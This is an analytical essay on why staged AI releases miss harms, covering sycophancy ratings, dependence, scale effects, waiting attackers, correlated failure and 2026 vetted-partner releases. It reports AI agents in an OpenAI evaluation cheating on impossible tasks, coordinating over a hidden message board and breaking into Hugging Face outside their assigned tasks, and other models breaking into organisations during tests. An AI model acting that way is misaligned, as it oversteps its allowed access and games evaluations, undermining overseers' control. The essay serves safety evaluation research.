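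In the trial of relationship-seeking models described earlier, Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings also overstate how much people will like a model later. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the lead had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. Developers can't reliably fix this by asking whether a model is helpful instead of whether it is engaging. Helpfulness ratings showed no real difference between the two versions at any point in this trial, but in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

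Ratings from real use show a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to look for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case, in which a user might come to believe something false, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

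When there were signs that harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average. Where users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message it had written, ratings were well below average, probably because many of them regretted it. Ratings may therefore be fairly good at detecting harm that people recognise, but poor at detecting harm to their judgement. This evidence is observational and comes from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

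Developers could partly address this by asking for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) compared models trained on people's immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. The models trained on immediate feedback satisfied people more at the time, while the others got higher ratings in hindsight and gave advice that served people better. But someone who has come to believe something false may still be satisfied with it in hindsight.

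Reading conversations can reveal problems that ratings don't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a small two-day pilot with 119 people before a larger trial of chatbots that give relationship advice. They read the conversations to check that the system was working, noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a discussion, and changed its instructions before the main trial. Participants might well have rated this behavior highly.

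### Harms that outlast the test

Even a stage that measures the right outcome will miss harm that develops after it ends. In CAST, the two drugs were associated with 34 extra deaths over ten months. If those deaths had occurred at a steady rate, a two-week trial of the same size would have had only one or two, too few to distinguish from chance.

Dependence on a chatbot also takes time to develop. If the lead that Kirk and colleagues measured shrank steadily, the relationship-seeking versions would still have been almost 8 points ahead after two weeks of daily use, and a company that stopped testing then would have chosen one of them. Most of the growth in attachment mentioned earlier, seen as sadness at the end of conversations, came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. A stage in which users never lose access might miss it.

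By the end of the four weeks, 23% of participants liked the chatbot less but felt more distress at parting from it, a pattern that the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. About one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. The pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, and the study was too short to tell whether it would have faded or grown worse.

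Longer studies are mostly observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots and found that their initial level of use had no significant direct link with later well-being, but that people who kept up heavy use tended to be worse off later. A survey early in a release might therefore find nothing to worry about. However, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavy use may be linked to lower well-being because unhappy people use chatbots more.

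### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let interested users try a model and comment on it in an "alpha" stage before launch. Its first statement had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

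Of these changes, the tests are the easiest to follow from outside. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests and decided it had to speed up that work. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. By October, OpenAI also had a test for emotional reliance, a closely related fault that it later included in its deployment simulations.

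Outsiders would find it much harder to check the promise to block launches, since companies seldom announce updates they decide not to release. But they can see that the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Some of the promised changes would also help more than others. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, and it would have favoured the relationship-seeking models less. But the sycophantic chatbot in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues stayed ahead for all three weeks. An opt-in stage would mostly attract enthusiasts, and if OpenAI only counted their ratings, it would repeat the original mistake with a less representative group. Letting testers' judgement block a launch is the most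 direct remedy, because some testers had noticed the problem in this case.

### Didn't wide release find the fault anyway?

A defender of fast releases could say that the process worked, because real users found within days what OpenAI's tests had missed, and a rollback fixed it about as quickly. OpenAI makes part of this argument itself when it says that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Wide release probably did add something that the A/B test lacked, because people could share the silliest replies, and flattery is much easier to recognise when it is aimed at somebody else. One user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", for example, was told that the idea had potential. For a fault that is merely annoying, a few days of exposure may well be better than months of extra testing.

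But restoring the old version doesn't help someone who has already acted on the new one's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. A man who stopped his medication on Saturday because the chatbot praised his decision could be in hospital by Monday. If the update led one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users to do something irreversible, that would be 500 people. Limiting the update to 1% of users would have reduced that number to about five, but OpenAI would still have needed another way to detect the fault, because its A/B test had missed it.

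Users also noticed the fault quickly because it was new and obvious. Their complaints alerted OpenAI to a sudden increase in flattery, and the rollback removed only that increase. The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

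The harms that developed more slowly took much longer to discover. In March, Altman and other leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute these cases to the April update, and some might have happened anyway. OpenAI withdrew that update within five days of starting its release, but didn't replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model until August.

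## Which harms arise only when many people or agents use the system?

Some harms won't appear in a small stage, however well the developer measures them, because they depend on how many others have the system. Statisticians call this *interference*, which means that one person's outcome depends on who else gets the treatment, or on how many people do. By contrast, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users in individual conversations, so a small stage that measured sycophancy could have caught the problem.

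Write *Y*(1, *s*) for the average outcome among people who have the system when a share *s* of the population has it, and *Y*(0, *s*) for the average among people who don't. An A/B test on 1% of users measures

*Y*(1, 1%) − *Y*(0, 1%).

But the developer wants to know how a world in which everyone has the system compares with one in which nobody does:

*Y*(1, 100%) − *Y*(0, 0%).

Analysts usually treat these as the same when they evaluate a trial, assuming that *s* makes no difference. If it does, the A/B test's estimate can be far too high or far too low. Collecting more data won't help, because both groups are observed while few people have the system. Splitting users evenly doesn't help either, because both groups are then observed while half of people have it.

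### Markets and institutions

Suppose a chatbot writes excellent cover letters. While few people use it, an employer who reads one of its letters will think the applicant took unusual care, and may offer an interview. As more applicants use it, good letters become common and employers stop relying on them. The chatbot then no longer helps applicants get interviews, people who write well without it lose an advantage, and employers find it harder to pick the best applicant.

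*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the start of this process on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers apply for them. The site gave some workers an AI tool that writes cover letters, and their letters became better tailored to the job. After the site introduced the tool, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead, which probably hurts newcomers who have none. The fall was immediate, which suggests the tool caused much of it, though other causes, such as workers using chatbots from elsewhere, may have contributed.

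*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) uses data from the same site to simulate the extreme case in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers who can learn enough from work histories would probably lose less. An A/B test of the tool would miss this loss, because workers with and without the tool would face the same sceptical employers, and the employers wouldn't be in the test.

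Economists have studied this problem for longer in programmes that help people into work. *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs* (Lise, Seitz and Smith, 2005) examined a randomised Canadian pilot that paid single parents to leave welfare for full-time jobs. After a year on welfare, a parent had twelve months to find such a job. The programme then paid half the difference between her earnings and a set level, for up to three years. After 12 months, the share of people still on welfare was about 18 percentage points lower in the group with the offer than in the control group.

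Lise and colleagues then built a model of the labour market in British Columbia and used it to estimate what would happen if everyone on welfare received the same offer. The table gives their results in millions of Canadian dollars, per 1,000 workers over five years.

| | Judged as a pilot | At full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Change in economic output | +2.38 | −0.88 |
| Cost of running the programme | 0.13 | 0.15 |
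| Economic cost of the extra taxes | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Net result | +1.76 | −1.98 |

The pilot calculation assumes that every job a participant takes is a new one. In the full-scale model, participants take some jobs that other unemployed people would have had, and some people stay on welfare longer to qualify. Welfare also becomes more attractive, so workers can hold out for better pay, which makes hiring less profitable and causes some firms to close. The small fall in employment, from 90.15% to 89.72%, is enough to turn a gain into a loss.

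The model deserves some trust because Lise and colleagues fitted it without data on the people who received the offer, and it still predicted their behaviour well. In a second experiment, new welfare recipients learned that they would qualify if they stayed on welfare for a year. This raised the share who stayed by 3.9 percentage points, close to the model's prediction of 4.3. But Canada never introduced the programme widely, so nobody could check the model's predictions for a full-scale programme.

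More direct evidence of displacement comes from Denmark. Gautier, Muller and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, found that after a programme for unemployed workers began, people in the same regions who weren't in it found jobs more slowly, relative to workers elsewhere. Interference can also make a pilot understate a programme's benefits. Lise and colleagues cite a model of Swedish adult education in which the full effects were 1.5 to 2 times as large as a pilot-style estimate. A developer therefore can't correct for interference by lowering every pilot's estimate.

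### Adversaries who wait

A fraudster who finds a way round a model's safeguards has good reason to wait for general release before using it. During a small early stage, the developer is watching closely, knows who has access, and may fix the weakness before the fraudster makes any money. After general release, he can reach more victims and hide among millions of users. Some of the 76 experts surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection to staged deployment. Little misuse in an early stage could therefore mean either that the model is hard to misuse or that attackers are waiting.

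Attackers also share what they learn. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious, and each malicious user has a 1% chance of finding a way round the safeguards. A stage with 1,000 users will contain about one malicious user, so the expected number of people able to misuse the model is 0.01. Among 10 million users, about 10,000 will be malicious and about 100 of them will succeed. If those 100 publish the method, all 10,000 can use it. A 10,000-fold increase in users has then produced a million-fold increase in the expected number of people able to misuse the model.

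Attackers base later queries on what worked before, which makes this a different problem from forecasting the worst of a larger number of queries, as in the extreme-value method described earlier. They will also respond to each repair. A safeguard that stopped 99% of attacks in March may stop far fewer in June, after people have had three months to study it.

Expert testers can stand in for attackers to some extent. But *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), points out that their testing depends on their imagination, knowledge and skill, and that people typically discover new kinds of failure only when a system reaches the wider public. A developer can narrow the gap between testing and public use by giving testers more time and letting them pool their methods, as real attackers would.

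A developer can also assume that someone will eventually get round the safeguards, and test how much harm that person could do with the model. A few experts working without the safeguards can learn a good deal about what the model would let attackers do, even though a small stage can't show how attackers will behave after general release. If the experts find that the model would let attackers do very little, the developer has much less reason to worry about those who are waiting for general release.

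### Agents acting together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models being tested were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began to look for ways to cheat usually had one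 of these.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents also divided the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of theirs. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. METR concludes that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

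The exact numbers are less certain than this conclusion. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to review over a thousand very long transcripts. A small part of the record was also missing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise.

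Tests of single agents could have revealed some of the behavior that led to the attack. A tester could give one agent an impossible task and see whether it cheats. The tester could also plant a message from an imaginary fellow agent that proposes something forbidden, and see whether the agent refuses, reports it or joins in. More than half of the agents that used the message board went on to join the attack. If half of all agents joined in after reading a planted message, ten runs would almost certainly include at least one that did. But fewer might join in, because a single message is much less persuasive than a board where hundreds of agents are already at work.

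Tests of single agents are likely to miss a rare act that affects the whole group even if only one agent does it. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would set up a way for the others to communicate. A developer that tests 100 agents separately has about a 2% chance of seeing this, but if it then runs 20,000 agents together, it should expect four to do it. Separate tests also can't show how agents will divide up work, or whether some will sacrifice their own tasks for the group, because an agent tested alone has no others to cooperate with.

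The number of agents running at the same time is a form of exposure that a developer can raise in steps, such as from one agent to 10, 100 and 1,000. At each step, the developer could examine what the agents do jointly as well as what each does alone. It should also check that the agents are actually separate. If 1,000 agents have been sharing information, they provide something closer to one observation than to 1,000, and any failure rate calculated from them will look more precise than it is.

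### One fault that reaches everyone

When many organisations build on the same model, a fault in it can affect all of them at once, which is called *correlated failure*. This makes harm worse when organisations normally cover for one another. For example, a hospital whose software fails can send patients to another hospital only if that one is still working.

Suppose that 10,000 clinics use AI to sort urgent messages from patients, and that the software fails at each clinic on 1% of days. If every clinic has different software, the software fails at about 100 clinics on a typical day, and neighbouring clinics can help. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still 100 failures a day, but all 10,000 clinics lose the software on the same day, about one day in 100.

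A pilot with 20 clinics for 30 days would give the developer 600 clinic-days of data. If each clinic had a 1% chance of failure per day, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.2% if failures were independent, but 74% if a shared fault made all the clinics fail on the same days. By the rule of three, 600 clinic-days without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate if failures were independent. But a shared fault would have had only 30 chances to appear, one per day, so the correct bound is about 10%. Running the pilot for longer would lower this bound, but adding clinics wouldn't. Even if the fault did appear, the 20 clinics could send their patients to others outside the pilot, and the developer would see little harm.

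Earlier cases show how quickly one fault can spread. A faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 reached all ChatGPT users within about a day, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they shared software that let them pass stopped school buses. But people still had other chatbots and other ways to travel. Losing every alternative at once would plausibly cause extra harm, but these cases don't show how much.

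A developer can reduce the danger by updating its customers on different days and leaving some on the older version for a while. This works best if neighbouring clinics are on different versions. It doesn't help with a fault that both versions share.

### What experts say about staging

Uuk and colleagues asked experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI, including staged deployment. Experts who favoured it said it helps developers detect unforeseen risks early, observe real effects at a small scale and adjust their safeguards. They also noted that it is common in other industries.

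Others objected that staging may miss attackers who wait for a later stage, and risks that emerge only at larger scale or among more varied users. They also pointed out that staging doesn't apply to models with public weights, and that a developer may struggle to define the stages. One of them thought restricted early access could create inequality. Another worry was that a developer that gets through several stages without trouble may become more confident than the evidence justifies.

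The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities include incident reporting but not staging. Between 70% and 91% of the experts surveyed agreed that incident reporting would work, depending on the type of risk. This makes sense for harms that need scale, because reports keep arriving after general release. However, these are opinions about what would work, and only 25% of the people invited took part. Of those who took part, 8% worked in industry. The survey also asked them to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator checked their work, which makes every measure look better than it may turn out to be.

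Weidinger and colleagues name two weaknesses of staged releases and pilots. First, the results may not hold in new settings, and a small experiment can find effects that disappear once adoption is widespread, for which they cite an earlier version of the Canadian study. Second, a realistic pilot requires some real deployment, which could itself be unsafe. For harms that arise only at scale, a larger pilot reduces the first weakness but worsens the second, because it exposes more people to the harm.

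### Varying the share of people exposed

The developer can partly avoid this problem by randomising whole towns, firms or markets instead of individuals. If everyone in a few towns gets the tool, the developer can observe the effects of full exposure there while most of the country remains unexposed. The developer can learn more by also varying the share of people who get the tool in each town.

Suppose a company has a tool that writes job applications. The company randomly divides 100 towns into five groups of 20. Depending on a town's group, it gives the tool to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the job seekers there, chosen at random. The made-up results below show the percentage of job seekers who find work within three months.

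| Share with the tool | People with it | People without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 46% | 38% | 40% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 40% |
| 75% | 42% | 34% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | – | 40% |

Wherever some people have the tool and others don't, those with it do better by 8 percentage points. An ordinary A/B test would find the same advantage and the company would probably release the tool. But the last column never changes, because each job that the tool wins for one person is a job that somebody else loses. The company can now separate three effects. At a share of 50%, they are:

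- the advantage of having the tool, *Y*(1, 50%) − *Y*(0, 50%), which is 8 points
- the effect on people without it, *Y*(0, 50%) − *Y*(0, 0%), which is −4 points
- the effect on everyone, the overall average minus *Y*(0, 0%), which is zero

Without the towns where nobody has the tool, the company couldn't tell that people without it in other towns were doing worse than before.

A developer can plot the rate of a harm against the share of people exposed to the system. If a tool causes 1, 2 and 3 cases per 1,000 people at shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, a straight line predicts 4 cases at full exposure. If it causes 1, 4 and 9, harm is rising with the square of the share, and extending that curve predicts 16. A developer that stopped measuring at 25% and assumed a straight line would have expected 4 cases either way. It can raise the share in steps and stop if the curve steepens, although it could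 still miss a sudden jump between 75% and 100%.

*Do labor market policies have displacement effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used these five shares to test job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 French labour markets. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have found a stable job. J-PAL, a research network that studies policies against poverty, puts the gain at 2.5 percentage points and notes that it had disappeared after twelve months. The gain seems to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who were not offered help, especially in weak labour markets. Crepon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit, which would not have shown up if they had only compared individuals with and without an offer.

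Only 35% of the people with an offer enrolled, so even in the markets where every eligible job seeker had one, perhaps a third received the counselling. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, since a whole town may have access to a tool but not all of it may use it. The plot should therefore show how many people used the tool as well as how many could have.

The design also gives less precise estimates, because towns differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. Suppose each town in the example has 1,000 job seekers, and the share who find work typically varies by 4 points between towns. The company could compare the 20 towns at 0% with the 20 at 100%, but it could reliably detect only a difference of about 4 points or more, despite having 20,000 people in each group. Randomising the same people individually would let it detect a difference of about 1.4 points, but would not measure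 the effect of everyone in a town using the tool.

### What this design cannot reach

Varying the share works best when the harm stays within the unit that the developer randomises, as it mostly does in a local job market. Freelancers on some websites compete worldwide, so there the developer might randomise types of work instead of places, such as translation and web design, and accept that some people do both. Damage to trust in national news isn't confined to any local area. The experiment may also end before institutions change, for example before universities stop asking for essays because they no longer trust them.

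The design reveals little about adversaries. Criminals elsewhere can wait until the experiment ends, and a method discovered in one town will work in all of them. The design also measures correlated failure poorly. If one fault hits every exposed town on the same day, the developer has observed only one such event, however many towns were exposed. Unexposed towns can also help the affected ones in a way they couldn't after general release.

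To test groups of agents, the developer can vary how many share an environment and compare several groups of each size. Unlike simulated people, these agents can be the same ones the developer plans to release. But agents in real use will also meet other companies' agents and people with conflicting instructions, and copies of one model can't reproduce those interactions. The test can also be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart. The developer therefore has to secure the environment against the whole group before adding more agents.

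Simulating a population of people requires more assumptions. A developer could follow Lise and colleagues by building a model from data on people without the system, checking whether it predicts what happened to the people in a small stage, and only then using it to estimate the effects of full release. A model that passes this check may still be wrong about how employers, criminals or other people outside the stage will respond, because the small stage gave them little reason to change what they do.

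## What have releases to vetted partners shown about wider release?

In 2026 AI companies began limiting some of their strongest models to partners that they or the US government had approved, mainly because the models had become good at finding security flaws in software. The releases let some defenders repair their systems first, but they were much less useful for predicting what would happen when the public got a model. Developers choose partners who seem unlikely to misuse a model, so the partners' good behaviour is weak evidence of how others will behave. Anthropic also changed the safeguards, and apparently the model, when it gave the public access.

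### The releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it to organisations in the Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version, to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that only about 20 customers could use it at first.

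| Model | First users | Main safeguards | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Project Glasswing partners | Vetting | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June |
| Mythos 5 (June) | A small group of vetted partners | Vetting | Taken offline within days, later restored to some US organisations |
| Fable 5 (June) | The public | Limits on what the model will do in risky areas | Taken offline within days |
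| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | About 20 customers approved by the US government | Vetting, and safeguards that OpenAI called stronger | Public release in July |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | A limited set of organisations | Vetting, then limits on advanced cyber requests | Wider release, which OpenAI planned to begin within days |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | Vetting, and storage of conversations for 30 days by default | Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, came out alongside it |

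Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

The partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got Fable 5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of its lead over competitors by doing so. This comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter that is very critical of Anthropic. The newsletter also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls, so it could cut such users off, which Stability AI could not do after its weights leaked. But if outsiders can get in on the first day, the developer can't assume it knows everyone using the model.

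By November the restricted release no longer came before the wider one. Tech Trenches dates both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to 9 November, so partners' experience with Mythos 5.2 could not have informed the release of Fable 5.2. Anthropic now has two versions of one model, and the version for people it has checked has fewer safeguards. OpenAI also released a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* page lists under 5 November.

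Anthropic's test results show how much this arrangement depends on safeguards. On a test of rediscovering known security flaws, Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, succeeded 78.3% of the time. Opus 5.5, a product for ordinary customers, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. It also beat Mythos 5.1 on another cybersecurity test and on a test of protein design. A customer who completely bypassed Opus 5.5's safeguards would therefore have had a model at least as capable on these tests as the restricted one.

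### What trusted partners can reveal

Vetted partners can tell the developer how well a model finds flaws and whether it makes dangerous mistakes during honest work. An agent that deletes the wrong files will do so even for careful users. A partner stage is therefore a reasonable source of evidence about such accidents, although security teams may use the model quite differently from accountants or students.

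The number of partners matters even when they run many tasks. Suppose 20 organisations run a million tasks between them without a serious accident. If accidents depend on how an organisation has set up its systems, the developer has only 20 observations, and up to 14% of organisations could still have a setup prone to accidents (at 95% confidence). With 150 organisations, that upper limit falls to 2%.

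Adding more vetted partners won't help a developer much in predicting deliberate misuse, because good vetting keeps out the people who would attempt it. The developer therefore has no misuse rate among partners to reweight to match the public. It has to estimate misuse from the results of experts it hires to attack the model and from what it sees once the public has access.

Many of the serious incidents of 2026 happened before the models were released even to vetted partners. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Few people were using the models, but exposure was high in other ways because the models had powerful tools and, in some cases, unintended internet access.

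Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was 1 in 47,000, and a check of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including one. A release to partners after such a check would probably have begun before anyone knew about the fault.

### A new model and new safeguards together

In April, Anthropic planned to limit Mythos Preview to trusted defenders while it tried new safeguards on a less capable model. This is appealing because it avoids giving the public a dangerous model with untested safeguards. Partners' use of the stronger model helps the company learn what it can do, and ordinary use of the weaker model helps test the safeguards.

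The difficulty comes when the company combines the two results. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the weaker model, 2% of them get past the safeguards, and each of those 20 causes one unit of harm. Experts then estimate that the stronger model would let each successful attacker do 50 times as much harm. The combined forecast is 20 × 50, or 1,000 units.

But a stronger model is also a more attractive target. If 5,000 people try to misuse it, and they put in enough effort for 6% to succeed, 300 attackers will cause 15,000 units of harm. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of 15, even though both early measurements were right. The forecast could also be too high, because a more capable model may be better at recognising dangerous requests. The company can find out which is true only by testing the strong model and its safeguards together.

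The public first got that combination in Fable 5. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for vetted organisations. It says it developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, with safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. Even if Anthropic had first tried those safeguards on a weaker model, ordinary users had not had a model of this class with those safeguards before Fable 5.

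The partners' experience was also partly out of date. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an update to Mythos Preview that did better on tests of cybersecurity, biology and healthcare. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. If the June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, did too, then Fable 5 was stronger than the model the first partners had used. The users, the model and the safeguards would then all have changed at once, so Anthropic could not easily have told which change caused a problem.

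Within days, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. Two weeks later, Fable was still unavailable.

The reported weakness fits the worry about testing the parts separately, but this single case doesn't show how often the safeguards failed or that anyone used the weakness to cause harm. The suspension ended the public stage before Anthropic could learn much from it. Mythos 5 also went offline, so vetted defenders lost access to it over a dispute that mostly concerned the public version. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

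Security experts criticised the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. He found no risks beyond those already present in other public models, including Chinese ones, and said almost nobody in the security industry believed the order had a factual basis.

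If Stamos is right, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone, since an attacker could use another model. But Anthropic restricts Mythos because it considers the model's abilities unusually dangerous. Both can be right if the weakness exposed only a small part of what the model could do. If it exposed most of the model's abilities, either Stamos underestimated the risk or Anthropic overstated the case for restricting Mythos. To settle this, someone would have to give the same dangerous tasks to Fable with its safeguards bypassed and to its public rivals, then compare how far each got.

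Anthropic could reduce the design problem by adding a stage in which vetted users get the strong model with the public safeguards on. It could give this version to a random half of its partners and the less restricted version to the rest. Comparing the two groups would show how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Meanwhile, hired experts could spend several weeks trying to bypass the safeguards.

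Anthropic's published results allow a partial comparison of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, and the company attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. At least on that test, the safeguards seem to hinder honest scientists very little. The result doesn't show how much dangerous work they let through.

### Who chooses the first users?

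OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request, and the administration approved the first customers. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order setting up a framework under which the government could spend up to 30 days reviewing the national security risks of the most advanced models before public release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the framework when OpenAI announced Sol.

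OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". It also said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. However, OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about the model, especially in combination with other tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have limited the release if the government hadn't asked.

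The case for government review is reasonable, because officials may know about attacks that a company does not and they have no product to sell. Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But requiring tests is different from choosing a company's customers, a power that a government could use to reward its friends. Anthropic had some reason to worry about that, because it was suing the administration over a separate dispute.

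Officials who choose customers on security grounds will also tend to pick large, well-protected organisations, which are likely to have fewer problems with a model than a small business would. A month with few problems among 20 such customers is therefore weak evidence that a general release would go well. OpenAI didn't name any of the customers when it announced the model, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how typical they were.

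A bank with early access to a model can repair its systems before criminals have anything similar, while a small hospital without access can't. Criminals may then turn to the hospital because the bank has become harder to attack. This inequality is smaller when partners maintain software that everyone uses. If a partner repairs a flaw in a common web browser, the hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update. Developers who want to protect the most people should therefore favour partners who maintain shared software over partners who mainly protect themselves.

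Access became even more unequal in June, because the directive excluded foreign nationals regardless of their work, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. Anthropic has since opened applications to security teams and life scientists. This is fairer than choosing partners by invitation, although a small team may still struggle to prove that it is trustworthy.

A longer list of partners also makes it more likely that somebody will leak access. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 partners and 78% with 150. Keeping the list short limits that risk but leaves more people unprepared. Either way, the delay before wider release can't last long, because competitors catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the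 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI).

### Did anyone forecast the wider stage?

A developer that believes a partner stage predicts public use could state its predictions before the public release and publish the results afterward. OpenAI has come closest to this with its deployment simulation of GPT-5.4. But it based those forecasts on the public's conversations with the previous model, so they didn't test whether partners' experience predicts the public's.

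For a model like Fable, a useful forecast might be that the safeguards will wrongly block fewer than 1 in 2,000 legitimate requests in the first month. The company could estimate this rate from partners' use of the safeguarded version, then check it against a sample of public requests. It could also forecast how many hours hired attackers would need to find a serious weakness after release, based on how long they needed before release.

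Companies might reasonably refuse to publish the second kind of forecast in advance, because a low number would encourage attacks. They could instead give it to an outside evaluator and publish it after fixing the weaknesses. That would still show whether the partner stage had predicted anything, and an unexpectedly bad result would be as informative as a good one.

### OpenAI's gates

OpenAI described its current system in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. A model goes through three stages, and needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next:

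1. In *research*, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated computing environments with no live internet access.
2. In *internal deployment*, employees use it for practical work.
3. In *external deployment*, it becomes available to people and organisations outside the company.

During research, OpenAI can't yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be separated from. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product.

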